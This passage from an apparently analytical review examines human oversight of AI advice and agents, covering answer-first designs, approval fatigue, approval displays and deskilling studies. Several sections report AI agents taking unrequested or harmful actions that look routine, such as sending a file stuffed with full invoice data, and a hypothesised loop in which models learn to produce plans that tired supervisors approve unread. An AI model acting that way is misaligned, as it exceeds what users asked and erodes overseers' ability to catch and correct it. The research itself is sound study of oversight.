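The firm can also score the answers people give before they see the AI's, and reward people for getting them right. A high score on answers given afterward may reflect only the AI's accuracy.

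### Why the first answer may be careless

Requiring people to answer first doesn't by itself give them a reason to think. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter with the 75% AI checks the 60% of applicants whose scores leave the most doubt, if the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the reward for a correct decision. If the firm makes the recruiter answer first but still pays only for the final decision, the recruiter can click anything, wait for the score, and then check the same 60%. Joint accuracy then stays at 96%. This is sensible for the recruiter, because the score shows which applicants are worth checking.

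A bonus for correct first answers can lead the recruiter to check before seeing the score. Suppose a correct final decision earns the recruiter $1, the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 20 cents, and a blind guess is right half the time. Checking first guarantees the bonus, while guessing earns it only half the time, so checking first adds half the bonus on average. The recruiter therefore checks first once that amount exceeds the advantage of waiting for the score.

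| AI alone is right | Joint accuracy with no bonus | Smallest bonus that makes the recruiter check first |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 98.6% | 1 cent |
| 75% | 96.0% | 8 cents |
| 87.5% | 96.3% | 22 cents |
| 100% | 100% | 40 cents |

With the bonus, joint accuracy is 100% in every row. The bonus never has to exceed 40 cents, because a better AI doesn't make a blind guess more likely to be right. The reward for correct final answers discussed earlier had to grow without limit. But the bonus buys less as the AI improves. Paying $8 in bonuses per 100 applicants yields four more correct decisions with the 75% AI, while paying $40 yields no more with a perfect AI.

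To pay such a bonus, the firm has to find out the right answer, at least for a random sample of cases. It also has to stop people from asking another AI before they answer, which is hard when anyone can open a chatbot on their phone.

### Other ways to make people think

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requirements to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead follow the AI based on a general view of how good it is. If so, an interruption might get them to look at the case itself.

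The software can delay showing its advice. Thinking about the problem during the delay takes the worker no extra time, because they have to wait anyway, but they can still choose not to think.

The AI can also give advice only on request. A worker who wants to save effort can easily click to get it, so this probably works best with people who already have a reason to care. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when money depended on their answers, people asked for AI advice much less often and were more likely to override the advice they got.

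The worker may instead have to give a reason for accepting the AI's answer, or predict what would happen if part of it changed. This takes more thought than a click, but a worker in a hurry can type a stock phrase.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates.

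The experiment compared six versions of the task:

- no AI
- the AI's suggestion with an explanation, shown immediately
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion and explanation only if the person clicked for them
- the suggestion and explanation after the person had given a first answer, which they could then change
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait.

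The last three versions use cognitive forcing. The analysis covers 199 online workers in the US and excludes people who often chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, normally with a different version in each. The first question in each block was for practice. They earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three batches earned another $3.

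The next table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the two versions that showed the suggestion immediately into one group and the three that used forcing into another.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

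Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance, but people who had no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. On these questions, people who saw the wrong advice immediately scored 41 percentage points lower than people who had no AI, and forcing narrowed that gap by 19 points.

Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but accuracy rose by only one point. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, but only about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing seems to have led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

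If those two effects stayed the same for other AIs, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. This is a problem for a principal with a good AI, because people using a 95% accurate AI have many more chances to reject good advice than to catch mistakes. The estimate is rough because it combines adjusted averages, and people might reject less advice from an AI they knew to be better.

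The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly. So the experiment shows that some kind of interruption can reduce over-reliance, but not that answering first works better than waiting.

### Who liked it, and who benefited

People rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. They found the task no more difficult. The abstract describes a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Most of the support for this comes from correlations in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

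Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thought, and split them in half by score. They report that forcing people to think mainly helped the half who enjoy it more, and warn that this approach could widen gaps between workers.

| When the AI was wrong | Enjoy thinking more: shown immediately | Enjoy thinking more: forcing | Enjoy thinking less: shown immediately | Enjoy thinking less: forcing |
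|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on what to replace | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right about what to replace | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right about that and the best substitute | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The evidence for this is mixed. Both halves of the participants got much better at identifying the ingredient to replace, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The gap appears mostly in the last row, where few people in either half gave the best answer. The paper tests the two halves separately, but a significant effect in only one half doesn't establish that the effects differ.

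The people who enjoy thinking also disliked forcing the most. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings barely changed. If a firm made forcing optional, the staff who would gain most from it might be the first to switch it off.

### Radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing professionals an AI's advice from the start with showing it only after they had answered. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and report which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and displayed a red flag if it was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight had to answer before revealing the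 output, and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same X-ray earlier.

The eight who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were more influenced by it. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The flag itself seems to have had an effect beyond the information behind it. When the AI's estimated likelihood passed the 60% threshold for a flag, the chance that a radiologist would report the finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the flag immediately and by 11 points among the others. The others had mostly settled their answers before any flag appeared, so their jump probably reflects real differences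 between the findings. That would leave about 13 points as the effect of the flag.

For findings that need immediate medical care, the order made almost no difference. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged findings when they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists took more care over these findings whatever the AI's output. If so, a firm may not need to make staff answer first on the decisions they already take most seriously.

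Overall, people were right 91% of the time when they saw the AI's output immediately and 90% of the time when they answered first, but 19 participants are too few to establish a difference that small. The AI alone was right 94% of the time. On findings where experts usually agree, answering first had one effect when the AI was right and the opposite effect when it was wrong.

| | AI shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
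|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that having people answer first would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The meal experiment gave a different threshold, and the margins of error are wide, but both results favour showing a very accurate AI's advice immediately.

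The radiologists who answered first took about as long as the others, averaging 191 seconds per X-ray compared with 189, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a substantial difference. Those who answered first still felt that the AI slowed them down. They rated it 2.5 out of seven for making them faster, while the others rated it 4.2. They also found it useful for only 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for the others.

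They were also less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding the AI hadn't flagged, they asked for a colleague's view 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. The researchers suggest that late advice is easy to disregard because reopening a finished judgement takes effort.

The answers radiologists give before seeing the AI's may be more useful to the firm than to the radiologists themselves. These first answers disagreed with the AI on about one finding in eight, or four per X-ray. The firm could send those findings to a second radiologist instead of relying on the first to reconsider. This would take extra time, but showing the AI's answer first hides some of the disagreements, because some radiologists move towards it before giving their own.

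### How far people move after answering

The radiologists ignored most late advice, but other people have given it much more weight. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read testimony about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's likelihood of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

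In the third case, where the AI's advice was misleading, judging before seeing its verdict didn't clearly help people judge correctly afterwards. Of those who judged first, 66% were right before they saw the verdict, but only 43% were right once they had seen it and had to confirm or change it. Among those who saw the verdict before making any judgement, 37% were right at first and 34% were right when they had to confirm or change it. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be chance. The larger gap between 66% and 37% isn't strong support for answering first, because the first group hadn't yet received the misleading advice.

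Only 17% of people adopted the wrong verdict outright, while about 45% ended up at "medium", which was also wrong. Those who chose "medium" seem to have noticed that the testimony conflicted with the AI and compromised between the two.

When the AI was right, seeing its verdict before judging helped. Of the people who had seen it, 63% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with 260 people and nine cases. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, people who had already seen that verdict rated the chance of guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for those who hadn't.

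When people estimate a number, they can end up partway between their own figure and the AI's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people recorded a forecast, then saw a company AI's forecast and moved 38% of the way towards it on average. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' own estimates with those they made with an AI, and found an average shift of 51% towards the AI's. The pathologists shifted towards the AI whether its advice was better or worse than their own estimate, and they shifted more under time pressure.

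The earlier bakery example shows what a shift of this size might cost. The AI's forecasts had a typical error of 10 loaves and the manager's 15, and the best combination moved 69% of the way to the AI's forecast and reduced the error to 8.3. A manager who moves only 38% of the way has a typical error of

√((0.62 × 15)² + (0.38 × 10)²) ≈ 10.0 loaves

This is no better than the AI alone, so the manager's work adds nothing. If the firm instead averages the manager's first forecast with the AI's, it gets the full benefit of both. A decide-first workflow might therefore work best when the person who makes the first decision doesn't also make the second.

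People who answer first can even end up agreeing with the AI more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the work of an AI agent based on a language model, and six worked alongside it from the start. Those who answered first ended up agreeing with the agent more, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. The groups were tiny, and all five who answered first were specialists, while half of the others were still in training. The agent also gave evidence for its diagnosis, which may change more minds than a red flag.

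### Doctors with a language model

The clearest test with a language model is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 American physicians. The physicians received up to six difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with theirs and comment on both. The physicians could then revise their answers.

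| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, before any AI | 75% |
| Final answers, physician first | 82% |
| Final answers, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for answering first to an eight-point advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, not 87%. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, also notes that neither order beat the AI.

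The physicians who answered first did use the AI's advice. After seeing it, they improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI's written comments on their reasoning may have helped them see why they should change an answer.

The trial also offers indirect evidence that expecting AI help did not make first answers careless. The physicians knew that the AI would help them afterwards and received a flat fee of $100 or $199, so they had no financial reason to work hard beforehand. Yet their first answers scored 75%, compared with 74% for physicians in an earlier trial who worked on the same cases without AI help. These were volunteers in a one-hour session with a researcher present, and someone who has to give a first answer alone 50 times a day might behave differently.

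Six of the 43 physicians in the decide-first group didn't always follow the procedure, for instance pasting in the case without their own answer. The group averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without those six, the average was 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was statistically significant. Excluding them makes the groups less comparable, but it probably gives a better idea of how long the full procedure takes.

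The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering them, but in 48% of the decide-first cases that the researchers sampled, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. When it analysed the same cases without seeing any answers, its list included all three in only 3%. A physician who was wrong could therefore get apparently independent support for the mistake. The firm can prevent this by having the software save the AI's answer before showing the AI the worker's.

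### Asking people to question a plan

In many tasks, such as writing a report, a worker can't quickly record a first answer, and writing the whole report first would cancel out the time the AI saves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a lighter form of forcing for such work. An AI produced a plan for a writing task and a draft based on it, and 214 online participants had to judge whether the result was ready to use. Each participant did five tasks, three of which contained planted errors.

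Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Others had to say how the outcome would change if a step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. The abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore holds only compared with the other prompt. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a firm that chose a prompt by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

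The statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants gives the opposite result. In it, people with the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with people who had no prompt. But the model also reverses the ranking of all four groups and of the tasks, so that people appear to do better on faulty drafts, when in the raw data they did worse. The researchers may have accidentally coded accurate judgements as inaccurate in this model, in which case the adjusted result would be evidence that the assumptions prompt works. As it stands, the experiment doesn't settle whether either prompt is better than no prompt.

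### Compared with a less accurate AI

A firm can get its staff to look at each case instead of copying the AI's answer, either by giving them a worse AI or by making them decide before they see its answer. In the example in the next table, the firm's best AI is right 90% of the time, and staff correct 40% of its mistakes. Making them decide first raises that share to 60%, but they also change one more of the AI's right answers to a wrong one. Giving them an AI that is right 80% of the time makes them more alert still, and they correct 70% of its mistakes. Either change adds 30 seconds of work per case.

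| Per 100 cases | Best AI, shown first | Best AI, worker answers first | Weaker AI, shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| AI's mistakes that the worker corrects | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| AI's right answers that the worker spoils | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Right final decisions | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| Extra working time | | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

The weaker AI has the larger effect on vigilance, but the firm gains nothing because the extra corrections only offset the ten extra mistakes. Staff would have to correct 15 of its 20 mistakes to match the decide-first workflow. If staff time costs $40 an hour, the one extra correct decision from deciding first costs about $33.

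This advantage disappears if answering first makes people reject much more good advice. If they changed five right answers to wrong ones instead of three, joint accuracy would be 91%, lower than with either alternative. With changes as large as those in the meal experiment, joint accuracy would be about 89%, and the firm would do better to let the AI decide alone. If staff gave careless first answers, accuracy would stay at 92% and the time spent on those answers would be wasted.

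A firm can limit the damage by asking for a first answer only where it is likely to improve the decision, which is how Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing. If the effects in their experiment held, forcing would add about 4.6 correct answers per 100 cases when the AI is wrong 40% of the time, but lose about 3.8 when it is wrong 5% of the time. This suits selective automation, because a first answer is most likely to help in the cases that the AI leaves to people.

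None of the experiments described here compares a worse AI with a decide-first workflow. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy but not whether people answered before seeing its advice. Buçinca and colleagues did vary that, with an AI that was 75% accurate throughout. A direct test would need at least four groups, so that advice from both a better and a worse AI could be shown either before or after the worker's first answer. It would also have to record how long people take and how often they reject good advice, since the choice between the two remedies depends on both.

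## Does giving an AI less autonomy keep its supervisors engaged?

A principal can limit what an AI does by itself instead of making it less accurate or delaying its advice. The same model can recommend a payment, prepare it and wait for approval, or send it unless someone objects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang that defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. Three levels are enough to show how the supervisor's job changes.

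| What the AI does | What the supervisor has to do | What happens if the supervisor isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an action | Decide, then carry out the action | They may copy a bad suggestion |
| Acts after approval | Judge the request and click | They may approve a bad action out of habit |
| Acts unless stopped | Notice a problem and step in quickly enough | The bad action goes ahead |

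Products often combine levels of autonomy. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

A supervisor can approve an AI agent's request without thinking about it. If they approve everything, they have formal authority over each action, but the agent has the real authority. When nearly all the requests are harmless, the supervisor has as little reason to read each one as the clerk who had to check 100 invoices to find one error. Requiring approval for trivial actions too makes harmful requests a smaller share of the total, which could make the supervisor worse at catching them.

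Many requests also give the supervisor little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most requests in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script lets the AI agent run whatever code the script contains.

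### When automation fails

Most experiments that vary autonomy directly used simpler kinds of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. They call its main result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the automation takes on a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. Hospital automation, for example, might alert a doctor to abnormal symptoms, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers it.

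The researchers looked at how well people and automation worked together in normal operation, and how well people worked by hand after the automation failed. They also looked at workload and situation awareness, meaning how well people knew what was going on in the system. For each measure, they calculated a correlation that is +1 if the measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

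| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal operation | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally made normal operation better and breakdowns worse. The evidence for the last three rows is fairly weak, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06 in tests for a change only in the predicted direction. The correlations show how consistently each measure changed, not how much, because the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment only by whether they differed significantly.

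The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that a principal who is worried about breakdowns should let the AI analyse the information but have people choose the action. However, the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

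Even if the trade-off is real, less automation isn't always better. Suppose a highly automated system gets 98% of cases right in normal operation and 60% when the automation fails, while a less automated one gets 95% and 80%. The less automated system makes fewer mistakes overall only if the automation fails in more than 13% of cases. If a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as any other, the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

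Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no sign of the effect in their performance. Wickens and colleagues object that the simulated failure was in a plant valve, while the automation kept working. They add that the sample may have been too small, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern. They accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex real work.

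An AI agent that goes wrong may keep working and ask its supervisor to approve a harmful action that looks routine, whereas a breakdown is usually obvious.

### Do approval requests wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents make effective oversight harder, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to supervise the agent while doing their own job, and the agent produces plans, actions and written reasoning faster than anyone can read them. As approval requests pile up, people stop looking closely at what they approve (approval fatigue). When the agent rarely needs correcting, they also lose track of what it is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters.

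They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train later models on them. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, later models would learn to produce more of them, making the next supervisor's job even harder.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and nobody has shown that the feedback loop happens. But some AI developers accept part of the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched the AI agent depended on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several didn't always read the agent's reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention.

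Approval fatigue also differs from the crowding out in the economic models, where the worker bears only a small part of the loss from a mistake. People who run an AI agent on their own computer risk losing their own files, yet some still turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of file problems caused by AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's requests were uninformative (some involved both). Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. Nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how risky it is to turn approvals off.

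### Neglect or better-targeted attention?

Anthropic's February 2026 report describes how people supervise Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.)

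Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with AI agents from the start.

In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were following the work, but someone who notices that an AI agent is stuck might still miss a harmful command.

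Other data from Anthropic suggest that people don't always supervise AI most closely on the hardest work. When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that complex tasks have too many steps to approve individually. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less need to.

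Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show neglect, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. To find out whether users are checking, someone has to include a request they should refuse.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers to work on programming tasks in a mock environment, where they could approve or refuse requests to run commands. Partway through, the company changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

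The drop would be expected from approval fatigue, but testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Testers may have already been in the habit of approving commands at work, or may not have cared much about a mock environment where they had nothing to lose. People working on their own projects might do better.

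Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmations don't make people safe but wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's security claims.

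Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The system may also have flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than the other.

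### Fewer decisions at consequential points

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People clearly think about plans, though many users probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they spotted a danger.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that supervisors have limited attention. In its hypothetical example, a supervisor who gets five requests reads each carefully, while one who has already approved hundreds of routine actions approves a malicious one. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an AI agent act freely within set limits, reviewing related actions as a batch, and requiring explicit checks before consequential steps.

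A supervisor who sees fewer requests can spend longer on each, and more informative requests seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine, but the agent has already copied the full invoice data into that file. The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

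| What the display shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

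Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from showing a log to showing a summary of the consequence, could easily be due to chance, and the analysis wasn't preregistered.

These figures give a rough idea of what a firm could gain by sending its supervisor fewer, more informative requests. A supervisor who gets 300 short requests a day spends about 80 minutes on them and catches 45% of the harmful ones. If a filter instead picks out the 30 riskiest requests and shows their consequences, the supervisor spends about 17 minutes and catches 76% of the harmful requests they see. Filtering catches more harmful requests overall if the filter picks out at least 59% of them. The supervisor would also reject about four harmless requests a day instead of about 25. But half the requests in the experiment were harmful, and people would probably catch a smaller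 share if harmful requests were rare.

Simply reducing the number of approval requests may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action individually. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

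The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so most of the failures weren't due to careless rules. They didn't use the time they saved to look harder at the remaining requests. But 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a firm cut hundreds of requests to a few.

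Having fewer decisions to make might also make supervision more bearable. In grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants who disliked checking every answer felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or settling borderline cases. Faas and colleagues identified meaningful contribution as one thing people need from oversight work, but they didn't test whether it led people to catch more mistakes.

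A firm still has to decide which actions are consequential. Reviewers who labelled 125 actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately about which were risky. A simpler test is whether an action can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its data from other companies' AI agents could not be, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an AI agent that took 500 actions would need approval for about four. One of those approvals would be for the auditor's file, but the supervisor would catch the problem only if the request showed what the AI agent had put in the file.

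## Does effort saved today cost skill and knowledge later?

The models so far include only the effect of effort on the current decision. But people who work through a case properly also get better at later ones, so an AI that saves effort can leave a firm with less capable staff even as it improves their current decisions.

Workers and employers may both undervalue that practice. A bonus for correct decisions pays the worker only for today's results. A manager may not care about next year's results either, especially if trainees tend to take their skill to another firm.

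### A trainee over two years

Suppose a trainee checks tax returns prepared by an AI. In the first year, the firm can use an AI that is right 80% of the time or one that is right 90%. In the second year, it uses the 90% AI either way. The trainee checks the weaker AI's work more carefully, and so learns more about spotting mistakes.

| Per 100 returns each year | Weaker AI in year one | Better AI in year one |
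|---|---|---|
| Year one: AI alone is right | 80 | 90 |
| Year one: share of mistakes the trainee catches | 50% | 20% |
| Year one: right in the end | 90 | 92 |
| Year two: AI alone is right | 90 | 90 |
| Year two: share of mistakes the trainee catches | 70% | 30% |
| Year two: right in the end | 97 | 93 |
| Right over both years, out of 200 | 187 | 185 |

The better AI is two returns ahead in the first year but two behind over both years combined. A manager who looked only at the first year would choose it.

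The result depends on how often the AI is still wrong in the second year. Practice lets the trainee catch an extra 40% of the AI's mistakes, which makes up for the two returns lost in the first year only if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the firm expects a 98% accurate AI by then, practice adds only 0.8 correct returns, and the firm should use the better AI from the start. It should do the same if the trainee is more likely than not to leave after a year. Practice is more valuable if the trainee stays for many years, because it adds another four correct returns in each year that the AI stays at 90% accuracy.

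The example leaves out the trainee's extra effort in the first year, which also counts against the weaker AI. The firm could also provide practice in other ways. Suppose the trainee did 20 of every 100 returns alone, checked the better AI's work on the other 80, and learned just as much this way. If the trainee got 85% of the solo returns right, the firm would get 90.6 of every 100 returns right in the first year, slightly more than with the weaker AI.

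### Doctors who lose their AI for the day

The best-known evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI to spot growths in late 2021. The centres then did examinations with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

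Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The margin of error for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would have concluded that the AI raised the rate by about three points, although the rate was 28.4% before the doctors had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

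The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. But doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any extra growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

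*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinical skill loss. A Norwegian trial has since produced evidence against such a loss. The trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

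| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

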